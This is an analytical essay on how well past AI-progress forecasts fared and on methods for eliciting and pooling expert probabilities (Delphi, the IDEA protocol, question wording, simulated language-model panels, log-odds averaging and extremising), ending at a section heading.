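The best sample of expert opinion does not necessarily produce the best forecasts, and only outcomes can show who was accurate. The AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter, forecast developments up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the survey.

Nearly three quarters of the forecasters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of that group had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. They were far more confident of rapid progress than the ESPAI respondents.

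| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
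| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI), somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. For revenue, the median was only about half the actual figure. A small part of that error arose because the survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

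The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, particularly as OpenAI decided each outcome through its own ratings. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

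Forecasters who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th. Their results suggest that forecasting experience helps, though two people are too few to establish it.

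### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

LEAP's members were less accurate on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI outpaced most of their near-term expectations. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks.

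Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025, but does not say whether that score is for the hard section. If it is, AI passed the median forecast for 2026 before that year began.

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He advises reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. "Slightly" is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as they predicted. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, but if it did, a prediction of five years could mean 15.

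The results for FrontierMath fit his ranking. In 2025 the median member of the public expected AI to reach 50% by 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 97% for 2030 but only 32% for the end of 2026.

On this benchmark, the AI Digest's 421 volunteers, whose forecast for the end of 2025 was nearly exact, did better than LEAP's carefully selected experts. A group can represent expert opinion poorly and still forecast well. But when progress is fast, people who always expect fast progress will look skilled, and only a slowdown would show whether they could also predict one.

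Researchers also expected mathematical discovery to take much longer. In ESPAI's late-2024 round, their median date for AI to solve a long-unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. He had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance by 2040, but that question also counted solutions people found with substantial help from AI.

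Most forecasts of AI's commercial use were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026 may be too high.

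Todd also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the outcome was 5.7%. If he is referring to LEAP's question on working hours, respondents underestimated the level because they started from an outdated figure of 2% instead of the revised 4.1%. They overestimated the growth, expecting use to double when it actually rose by about 40%.

Todd has a stake in the comparison. He belongs to LEAP, scores his own forecasts alongside those of others, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He reports his misses, and the two formal forecasts that fell outside his stated range both underestimated the pace of progress. Where company leaders fall in his ranking is the least certain result, because public remarks are harder to score than written questions with resolution criteria.

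### From benchmarks to institutions

A reader of this record might raise every forecast for 2040. One argument for doing so is that deployment can't begin until the technology exists. If a system that can do a benefits office's work arrives in 2031 instead of 2036, agencies have nine years to adopt it before the end of 2040 instead of four. Suppose the chance that at least one large agency finishes adopting it is 5% within four years and 25% within nine. The earlier arrival then makes the milestone five times as likely, even if the forecaster still expects agencies to adopt technology at the same pace.

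Revenue strengthens the case, because customers pay for systems they use or hope to use. Todd also identifies two causes of his own errors. He had expected progress to slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and he had thought linearly about quantities that grow exponentially. Someone who makes the same mistakes about agents will expect them to spread later than they do.

Forecasters got some things right and overestimated others. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. High revenue doesn't mean that customers have cut staff, since a ministry can buy an AI assistant for each of its 100,000 officials and still employ all of them. The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

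Benchmarks also differ from office work. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, which was designed to resemble AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback. A benefits agency has incomplete files, claimants who appeal, and laws that change while cases are open. Researchers may also become more optimistic about AI in general while becoming less optimistic about particular jobs. Between 2016 and 2023, the ESPAI date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for machines able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons moved later. These changes reflect revised opinions about feasibility, not observed outcomes.

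The number of independent tests is smaller than the number of questions. Mathematics, programming and cybersecurity scores all rose as the same models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would be wrong about all three. Some forecasters have learned from their errors. Todd says that he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A reader who raised those later forecasts to offset his earlier errors would count the same correction twice.

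The forecasting record is a good reason to move estimates of when AI will be capable of a task to earlier dates, especially estimates that experts gave before 2026. It is also somewhat relevant to the agent milestone, which depends on how fast firms adopt software. It is little help in predicting whether an agency that has capable software will lose three quarters of its staff within 14 years, which is the harder part of the administration milestone.

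A survey organiser can start to build a more relevant record by asking candidates to forecast what will happen at institutions over the next two or three years. They could forecast what share of claims a named agency will settle without an official in 2028, how many staff it will then have, or whether its new computer system will start on time. LEAP already asks both short-term and long-term questions so that its researchers can compare people's accuracy on the short-term ones with their beliefs about the long-term ones. For these two milestones, the short-term questions should cover offices and software contracts as well as benchmarks.

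## Asking for the probability

Few experts have a probability for 2040 in mind before someone asks for one. Elicitation turns their beliefs into a stated probability, and the way it is done can shift their forecasts by decades.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi study in the 1950s as an alternative to committee meetings. Participants answer anonymously over several rounds. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three faults of meetings that this procedure should reduce: the person who talks most has too much influence, much of the talk is irrelevant to the problem, and members feel pressure to agree.

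The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer form of Delphi. Members study the question and answer it alone, discuss the answers, then answer again alone. The organiser combines the final answers using a mathematical rule. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) lists biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting among the protocol's uses.

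### From the briefing to the second estimate

Suppose ten experts are going to estimate the chance that a large public administration will be automated by 2040. The organiser first briefs them on the question, its resolution criteria and the steps to come, so that they all answer the same question. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, briefed their 76 participants through a conference call and written instructions. The participants forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a starfish that eats coral. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two of the 14 turned out to be ambiguous once the first answers came in.

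Next, panelists answer practice questions with known answers, to guard against overconfidence. In the first round of the reef study, for example, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 69% of the time. A panelist who gets such a result in practice has a reason to widen her ranges before the real question. She needs a fair number of practice questions to learn this. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) note in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* that scores for yes-or-no forecasts are unstable when a person answers fewer than 20.

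Each expert then makes a first estimate in private, so she can't copy a senior colleague. To estimate a probability under the IDEA protocol, she gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, such as 2%, 25% and 8%. Giving the low and high values first makes her think about how the milestone could happen and how it could fail to happen before she commits to a best estimate.

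For a quantity, such as an agency's staff in 2035, the expert also states how sure she is that her range contains the true number. If she gives 40,000 to 90,000 with a best estimate of 70,000, and is 60% sure, the organiser multiplies the distance from her best estimate to each end by 80/60 to get an 80% range of 30,000 to about 97,000. Members can then compare their ranges at the same confidence level, and anyone who disagrees with their own stretched range can change it in the second round.

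Each expert writes down her reasons along with the numbers. Two people may both answer 8%, one because she doubts the software and the other because she expects the civil service unions to block the cuts. Without the reasons, the organiser would see only agreement. Wintle and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly young researchers in psychology, whether 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. People who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate, although the researchers call this result exploratory.

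The panel then sees the anonymous answers. In a classical Delphi study, the organiser reports the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone outside them to explain why. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend sharing everyone's reasons. In an earlier experiment, they gave some people the group's averages, others the group's reasons, and others nothing, then asked everyone to estimate again. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often than the others, but their changes tended to improve accuracy, while the larger changes in the other two groups did not.

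Under the IDEA protocol, members discuss the answers with the help of a facilitator. In the reef study they discussed them by email for ten days, which exposed simple mistakes. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per two-minute survey because he was thinking of the percentage of coral cover, and he corrected his answer to 0.6, closer to the true value of 0.14. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town.

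Researchers disagree about whether experts should talk to each other at all. Dalkey ran ten experiments in which students answered some 350 general-knowledge questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. The IDEA protocol is meant to keep the benefits of discussion by not asking the group to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, for example, participants discussed emerging issues but scored them anonymously before and after. Rowe and Wright cite six studies that compared Delphi with a similar procedure that allows discussion between private estimates. Two favoured the procedure with discussion, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. For experts in several countries, written exchange costs less and seems to work nearly as well.

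Finally, each member makes a second estimate, again in private, so she can change her mind without losing face or keep her view against the majority. In the reef study, 44 of the 58 people who stayed for the second round changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, 254 estimates improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. On average, the estimates that improved moved 13 percentage points in the right direction, and those that got worse moved 11 points in the wrong direction.

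The reef study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers. Rowe and Wright's count is better evidence for the whole procedure. Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. However, most laboratory studies of Delphi used students, and researchers could check the answers in all these tests immediately or within months. For questions about 2040, discussion can correct misreadings but can't supply facts that nobody has yet.

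Further rounds add little accuracy. Rowe and Wright report one study in which accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another in which it stopped rising after the fourth. Experts also drop out as the rounds go on. If two experts still give 5% and 40% after three rounds and can explain why, the organiser should stop and report both estimates.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

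Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to a fixed-year question ("How likely is it that an agency will reach the milestone by the end of 2040?") and a fixed-probability question ("By what year will the chance be 50%?"). If she gives a 50% chance for 2050 when asked the first kind of question, she should answer 2050 to the second.

The 2023 round of ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, tested this. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each format for the whole survey. People with fixed-probability questions gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being feasible. The others usually gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the last period was 40 years because of an old mistake that the researchers kept for consistency.

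For those machines, the fixed-probability group's answers imply even odds by 2040, 17 years after the survey. The fixed-year group's answers imply even odds by 2057, 34 years after it. The groups were large random halves of the same sample, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. The fixed-year format also produced later dates in the earlier ESPAI surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally, which gave the published year of 2047.

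Each question format may suggest an answer. Mentioning a date 40 or 50 years away implies that such a wait is reasonable, while asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will do so fairly soon. A panel that wants a probability for 2040 should ask for it directly. As a check, it can then ask each member for the year by which she thinks the chance will reach 50%, and show her the two answers together if they conflict.

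The form can catch other mistakes. In ESPAI, 196 people gave lower probabilities for longer periods, although AI can't be more likely to reach a milestone within ten years than within twenty. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so they had probably read the three periods as mutually exclusive. Others wrote a calendar year such as 2033 where the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues could only correct or delete such answers afterwards, whereas an interviewer or a well-programmed form can flag them while the respondent can still clarify them.

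### "Every task" and "all occupations"

The largest wording effect in ESPAI came from two questions that seem to describe the same event. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned them to different respondents. Both questions concerned feasibility and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

| | Question about tasks | Question about occupations |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable", so that for any of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people |
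| Stated assumption | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions just before it | None about particular occupations | Dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks or earlier, but it is 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps of more than 60 years.

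Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several. One is that only the task question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. People who expect a war or another disaster to interrupt research would then give later dates for occupations. This can explain only part of the gap. A straight line between the task group's 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047 gives about 30% for 2037, while the occupation group gave 10% for that year. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see at least a two-thirds chance of a major disruption to science by 2037.

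The researchers also suggest that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, while "task" does not. The respondents' examples count somewhat against this. When asked for an occupation that machines would take over late, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77).

Thinking through particular jobs may also change people's expectations. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may remember difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite the instruction, because the automation of an occupation sounds like something that happens to workers. The survey can't separate these two explanations because it changed the wording, the assumption and the preceding questions together.

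The same problem could affect a panel on public administration. Its members may give very different probabilities for "software will be able to settle every kind of benefit claim" and "software will be able to replace every benefits caseworker". With a large panel, the organiser can give each wording to a random half and publish both results. In a panel of ten, two groups of five will differ by chance, so the organiser should ask everyone both questions and have them explain any difference between their answers.

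### Getting a figure for 2040 from other years

Published surveys often have no estimate for the year a reader needs. In ESPAI's 2023 round, respondents who were asked about fixed years gave probabilities for about 2033, 2043 and 2063, so any figure for 2040 has to come from a curve fitted to their answers.

Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The simplest curve between these two points is a straight line. It rises 40 percentage points in 20 years, or 2 points a year, which gives 30% for 2040.

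A log-normal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve, which allows for a long tail of late dates. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the years from 2026. The year 2030 is 4 years away, 2040 is 14 and 2050 is 24.
2. Take natural logarithms: ln 4 = 1.386, ln 14 = 2.639 and ln 24 = 3.178.
3. Find the centre and width of the bell curve. Half the probability lies below the centre, so the centre is 3.178. The 10% point of any bell curve lies 1.282 standard deviations below its centre, so one standard deviation is (3.178 − 1.386) / 1.282 = 1.398.
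4. Locate 2040. It lies (2.639 − 3.178) / 1.398 = −0.386 standard deviations from the centre, and about 35% of a bell curve lies below that point.

A gamma curve, the type that Grace and colleagues fit, gives about 33%. All three curves pass exactly through both of her answers, so we can't tell from them which curve is right. The estimate also depends on the starting year we choose. If she believes nobody could reach the milestone before 2028, the log-normal curve should start in that year, which gives 37%.

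The curves differ much more after her last answer. The straight line reaches 100% in 2075, when the log-normal curve that starts in 2026 is still at about 70%. Even between 2030 and 2050, her real view may match none of the curves. If she thinks nothing can happen until parliament passes a law, which she expects around 2045, she might put the chance by 2040 at 12%. Interpolation is reasonable for old surveys whose respondents can't be asked again, but a new survey should ask about 2040.

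### Anchors, 50% and very small probabilities

A figure supplied by the organiser can act as an anchor, pulling experts' estimates towards it. For this reason, Hemming and colleagues gave their participants past data only where it was public and the question would have been unclear without it. But without such data, an expert who doesn't know how many staff an agency currently has must guess. A good compromise is to collect a first estimate without the figures, then show them before collecting a second.

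People also anchor on their own first answers. In the reef study, the median participant who stayed for the second round changed only three best estimates and seven ranges across the 13 questions that the researchers could later score. Some of this reluctance may have been sensible, because people improved only about two thirds of the best estimates they changed.

An answer of 50% can mean that the expert thinks the event is as likely as not, or that she has no idea. Suppose 32 of 40 experts give a milestone a 10% chance and the other eight write 50% because they don't know. The mean is then 18%, though nobody believes the chance is near that, while the median is 10%. Answers can also pile up on a few convenient numbers, as they did in ESPAI. When Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress the world would have lost with half as much funding, computing power or other input, far more people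 than expected answered 0% or 100%, and the researchers suspected that some had misunderstood. The organiser should offer a "don't know" box and ask anyone who writes 50% whether she would take either side of a bet at equal stakes.

Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity or do comparable harm. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might weaken the effect.

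A form that accepts only whole percentages will cause difficulty for the administration milestone if some experts put it below 1%. They would have to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which may be ten times too high. Rowe and Wright advise asking for frequencies instead of probabilities or odds. The question could be: "Of 1,000 milestones that you consider exactly as likely as this one, how many would AI reach in time?" An answer of 3 would mean 0.3%. If the form shows example odds, every panelist should see the same ones, and the organiser should publish them with the results.

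### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, and specialists are expensive. Some researchers have therefore used language models to play the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a model five roles, including a malware engineer and a threat analyst. The model produced an estimate with reasons in each role, summarised the answers anonymously, and then revised each role's estimate.

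Lorenz and Fritz first tested such panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate and had the five roles estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results and descriptions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while the mean of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. The correlation between the estimates and the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The correlation fell sharply when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were using what they already knew about the agents.

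The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Subject of the human study | Result of the simulated panels |
|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker with AI help develops working malware | GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 |
| Ten quantities in a ransomware attack | Close to the human medians on probabilities, further away on counts such as the number of attackers |
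| Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, up to 2300 | About half the human median for 2050 under strong warming, and for 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6 |

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the simulated panels agree with human ones on most quantities and diverge most over long horizons. The ice-sheet results show less agreement than that suggests. Even for 2050, the nearest date in the study, the models' estimates under strong warming were half the human figure. An earlier study by Mueller and colleagues, which they cite, found only a moderate correlation between models' and people's ratings of future scenarios, and the models' ratings were too positive.

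Agreement with a human panel shows that a model can reproduce expert opinion, but not that the opinion is right. Nobody knows the true values in the three human studies. The experts on the LEAP panel badly underestimated AI's progress on programming and mathematics, and a simulated panel that matched them perfectly would have made the same errors. Language models also learn from published text, which probably includes surveys such as ESPAI. If a model gives a probability for 2040 close to ESPAI's, the model may be repeating the survey, and adding its estimate to a human panel would then count the same opinion twice.

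The benchmark tests do have true answers, but they mostly required a model to fill a gap among known results. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A forecast for 2040 must go much further beyond the known cases. Lorenz and Fritz describe their own evidence as partial validation. They also distinguish the quantities they study, such as an attacker's success rate under stated conditions, from events that will either happen or not.

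Agreement within a simulated panel is no sign of certainty either. In the ransomware study, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task at first and by only 0.5 after the roles saw the summary. Estimates from the same role on two different models still differed by 4.4 points, so five roles on one model are much closer to one opinion than to five.

These panels are more useful for testing a question before experts see it. In the ransomware study, both models gave surprisingly low estimates of the ransom. The question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay, but the written reasoning showed that most roles had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. Once the researchers made this condition explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run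 her draft question about public administration through such a panel in an afternoon and check whether any roles left out the contractors.

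## Combining the experts' answers

Suppose five experts give final probabilities of 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% that a large public administration will meet the draft's conditions by 2040. To publish one figure, the organiser has to pool these answers, which means combining them by a stated rule. Common rules give results ranging from 27% to 39%.

### Five answers under five rules

In the formulas below, n is the number of experts and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities.

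The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n, which here is (5 + 10 + 30 + 60 + 90) / 5 = 39%. It suits an organiser who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. If she planned to adopt the view of one of the five drawn at random, her probability before the draw would be 39%.

The median, here 30%, is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. With an even number of answers, it is halfway between the middle two. Using the median makes sense if some experts may have misread the question or tried to sway the result, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are.

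A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the other n − 2k. Leaving out one at each end gives (10 + 30 + 60) / 3, or about 33%. Trimming assumes that the outermost answers are the most likely to be mistakes and that the distances between the others are informative.

To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each expert's probability p to odds, o = p / (1 − p), then multiply the n experts' odds and take the nth root: O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The pooled probability is O / (1 + O). The calculation is easier with log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, because we can average them.

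| Answer | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.429 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Log-odds | −2.944 | −2.197 | −0.847 | 0.405 | 2.197 |

The log-odds add up to −3.386, and their mean is −0.677. This corresponds to odds of 0.508, or a probability of 0.508 / 1.508, which is about 34%. The rule assumes that each expert's log-odds equal the best available estimate plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative.

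Extremising moves a pooled value away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the log-odds become −0.677 × 1.5 = −1.016, which gives odds of 0.362 and a probability of about 27%. In general, a pooled probability p becomes pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). The method assumes that each expert has stayed closer to 50% than the group's combined knowledge would justify.

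The expert who answered 90% affects these results very differently, as we can see by changing or removing her answer.

| Rule | All five answers | Her answer is 99% | Her answer is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 39% | 41% | 26% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 34% | 45% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 27% | 43% | 11% |

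The expert who answered 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 39 percentage points. Her answer affects the median only by being above 30%, so 31% would have had the same effect. When the log-odds are averaged, her odds of 9 to 1 cancel the second expert's 1 to 9. If she changed her answer to 99%, her odds would rise from 9 to 99, and the probability implied by the geometric mean of odds would rise by 11 percentage points. That increase is reasonable if she has seen evidence that makes failure ten times less likely, but not if she just means "almost certainly" by "99%".

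An answer of 0% causes more trouble, because it makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever the other experts answer. The organiser needs to set a floor before she sees the answers, and her choice affects the pooled value. If the first expert had answered 0% instead of 5%, a floor of 1% would give 27%, and a floor of 0.1% would give 19%.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Random errors in experts' probabilities bias the mean in a way that they don't bias the median. Suppose the best estimate is 99%. No expert can be more than one point too high, but one can easily be 20 points too low, so the mean ends up below 99%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that this error pushes the mean towards 50%, and that averaging log-odds arguably avoids it.

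The geometric mean of odds also handles new information more consistently. Suppose a court ruling doubles every expert's odds. The geometric mean then doubles too, from 0.508 to 1.016, and the pooled probability rises from 34% to 50%, whether the experts update their answers before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled figure. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the result is 49% if the experts update first, but 56% if the organiser doubles the odds of the original 39%.

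The arithmetic mean has an advantage when a question has several outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that pooled odds don't guarantee this. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. An organiser could rescale the figures, but averaging the probabilities makes this unnecessary. Murphy and colleagues therefore used averages for LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, although they report medians for most other questions.

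*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared the rules on 899 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. One version gave more weight to more recent forecasts.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight to recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
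| The same, extremised from 50% by about 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremised from a base rate of 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Always answering 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230. Every pooling rule did far better, and the three simple rules had similar scores. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did. An organiser who wants to reuse a panel's 2026 answers in 2028 should therefore consider the age of those answers before the choice of pooling rule.

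### The case for extremising

Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone studies it. Five people then each find a different, independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, so each correctly answers 60%. Someone who had all five pieces would put the odds at 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Every simple rule for pooling the five answers gives 60%, which is much too cautious even though each person is well calibrated.

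Baron and colleagues' second reason for extremising is that forecasters who know they lack information rightly move their answers towards 50%. If this multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by a constant c below 1, multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1/c undoes it. The correction applies to the median as well as the mean, because everyone has moved towards 50%.

They tested the idea on the first year of a forecasting tournament about international events, in which nearly 2,000 people took part. For forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the factor that would have given the best scores was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For the others, it was 3.08 and 2.34. This fits the theory, since people who think they know less should give probabilities closer to 50%. The mean needed a larger factor than the median because its factor also has to correct for the effect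 of noise. After extremising, the less expert group's mean was slightly more accurate than the more expert group's.

Applying the factors for the more expert group to the five experts' answers would lower the mean from 39% to 25% and the median from 30% to 18%.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremised the geometric mean of odds instead. Their formula beat several widely used rules when tested on predictions of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 forecasters. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, those rules included the mean and the median, and the formula beat them even though the forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution it assumes. The best extremising factor remained uncertain and could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9. Raising the factor across that range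 would lower the five experts' combined probability from 31% to 7%.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later study of tournament data by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, separated the ways pooling improves accuracy. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of the information spread across the group. This supports the idea that an average leaves some of the group's knowledge unused.

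### What AI experts have in common

The argument depends on experts having different information. If the five people in the example had all read the same report, they would have one piece of evidence between them, and 60% would be the right answer. In the model from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the best amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A small step away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm.

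AI researchers presumably share much of their information, since they see the same benchmark results, try the same models and argue about the same essays. A Delphi study deliberately increases this overlap by having members read one another's reasons before making a second estimate. An organiser who extremises the second-round answers using a factor from a study of people who worked alone would correct for ignorance that the discussion has already reduced.

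Experts who disagree don't necessarily have different information. One of the people who developed the theory that Sevilla applies commented on his post that extremising makes less sense when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably know the same things. By that reasoning, answers from 5% to 90% would call for a lot of extremising. But two researchers can study the same evidence and give very different answers because they disagree about what it means.

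The distance to 2040 is another reason to be cautious about extremising. Baron and colleagues expect questions to need less of it when more of the uncertainty is of a kind that no available information could remove. For example, nobody can find out today how a parliament will vote in 2034. The average question in Baron and colleagues' tournament stayed open for 56 days, and neither they nor Satopää and colleagues tested forecasts made 14 years ahead.

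The starting point for extremising also matters. Sevilla's best-scoring version moved the pooled log-odds away from a base rate instead of away from 50%. The result is b + a(m − b), where m is the mean of the log-odds, b is the log-odds of the base rate and a is the extremising factor. Suppose all five experts would have given the milestone 10% before hearing any evidence specific to it. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197, so a factor of 1.5 gives −2.197 + 1.5 × (−0.677 + 2.197) = 0.083, or 52%. Extremising the same answers by the same factor from 50% gives 27%.

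The organiser therefore has to know what the experts believed before they looked at the evidence. Sevilla could use 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes", though he concedes that choosing this figure in hindsight was "in a sense cheating". No such record exists for an event that has never happened.

A panel on public administration is more varied than a conference of AI researchers, but this doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for extremising, because its members may know about different conditions that must all hold. Suppose the milestone requires both capable software and a new statute, and that people with no special knowledge give each an independent 30% chance. An engineer knows that the software will arrive, and a lawyer knows that the statute will pass. Both answer 30%, because each is unsure about the other condition. Extremising their average away from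 50% lowers it to 22%, although together they know that both conditions will hold. The theory behind Sevilla's method excludes such cases, because it assumes that each additional expert adds less than the one before. The organiser should ask the engineer about the software and the lawyer about the statute, and then combine their answers.

For a question about 2040, the headline figure should be the unextremised one. An extremising factor is worth using only if the organiser fitted it to earlier forecasts by similar people on similar questions.

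### Performance weights

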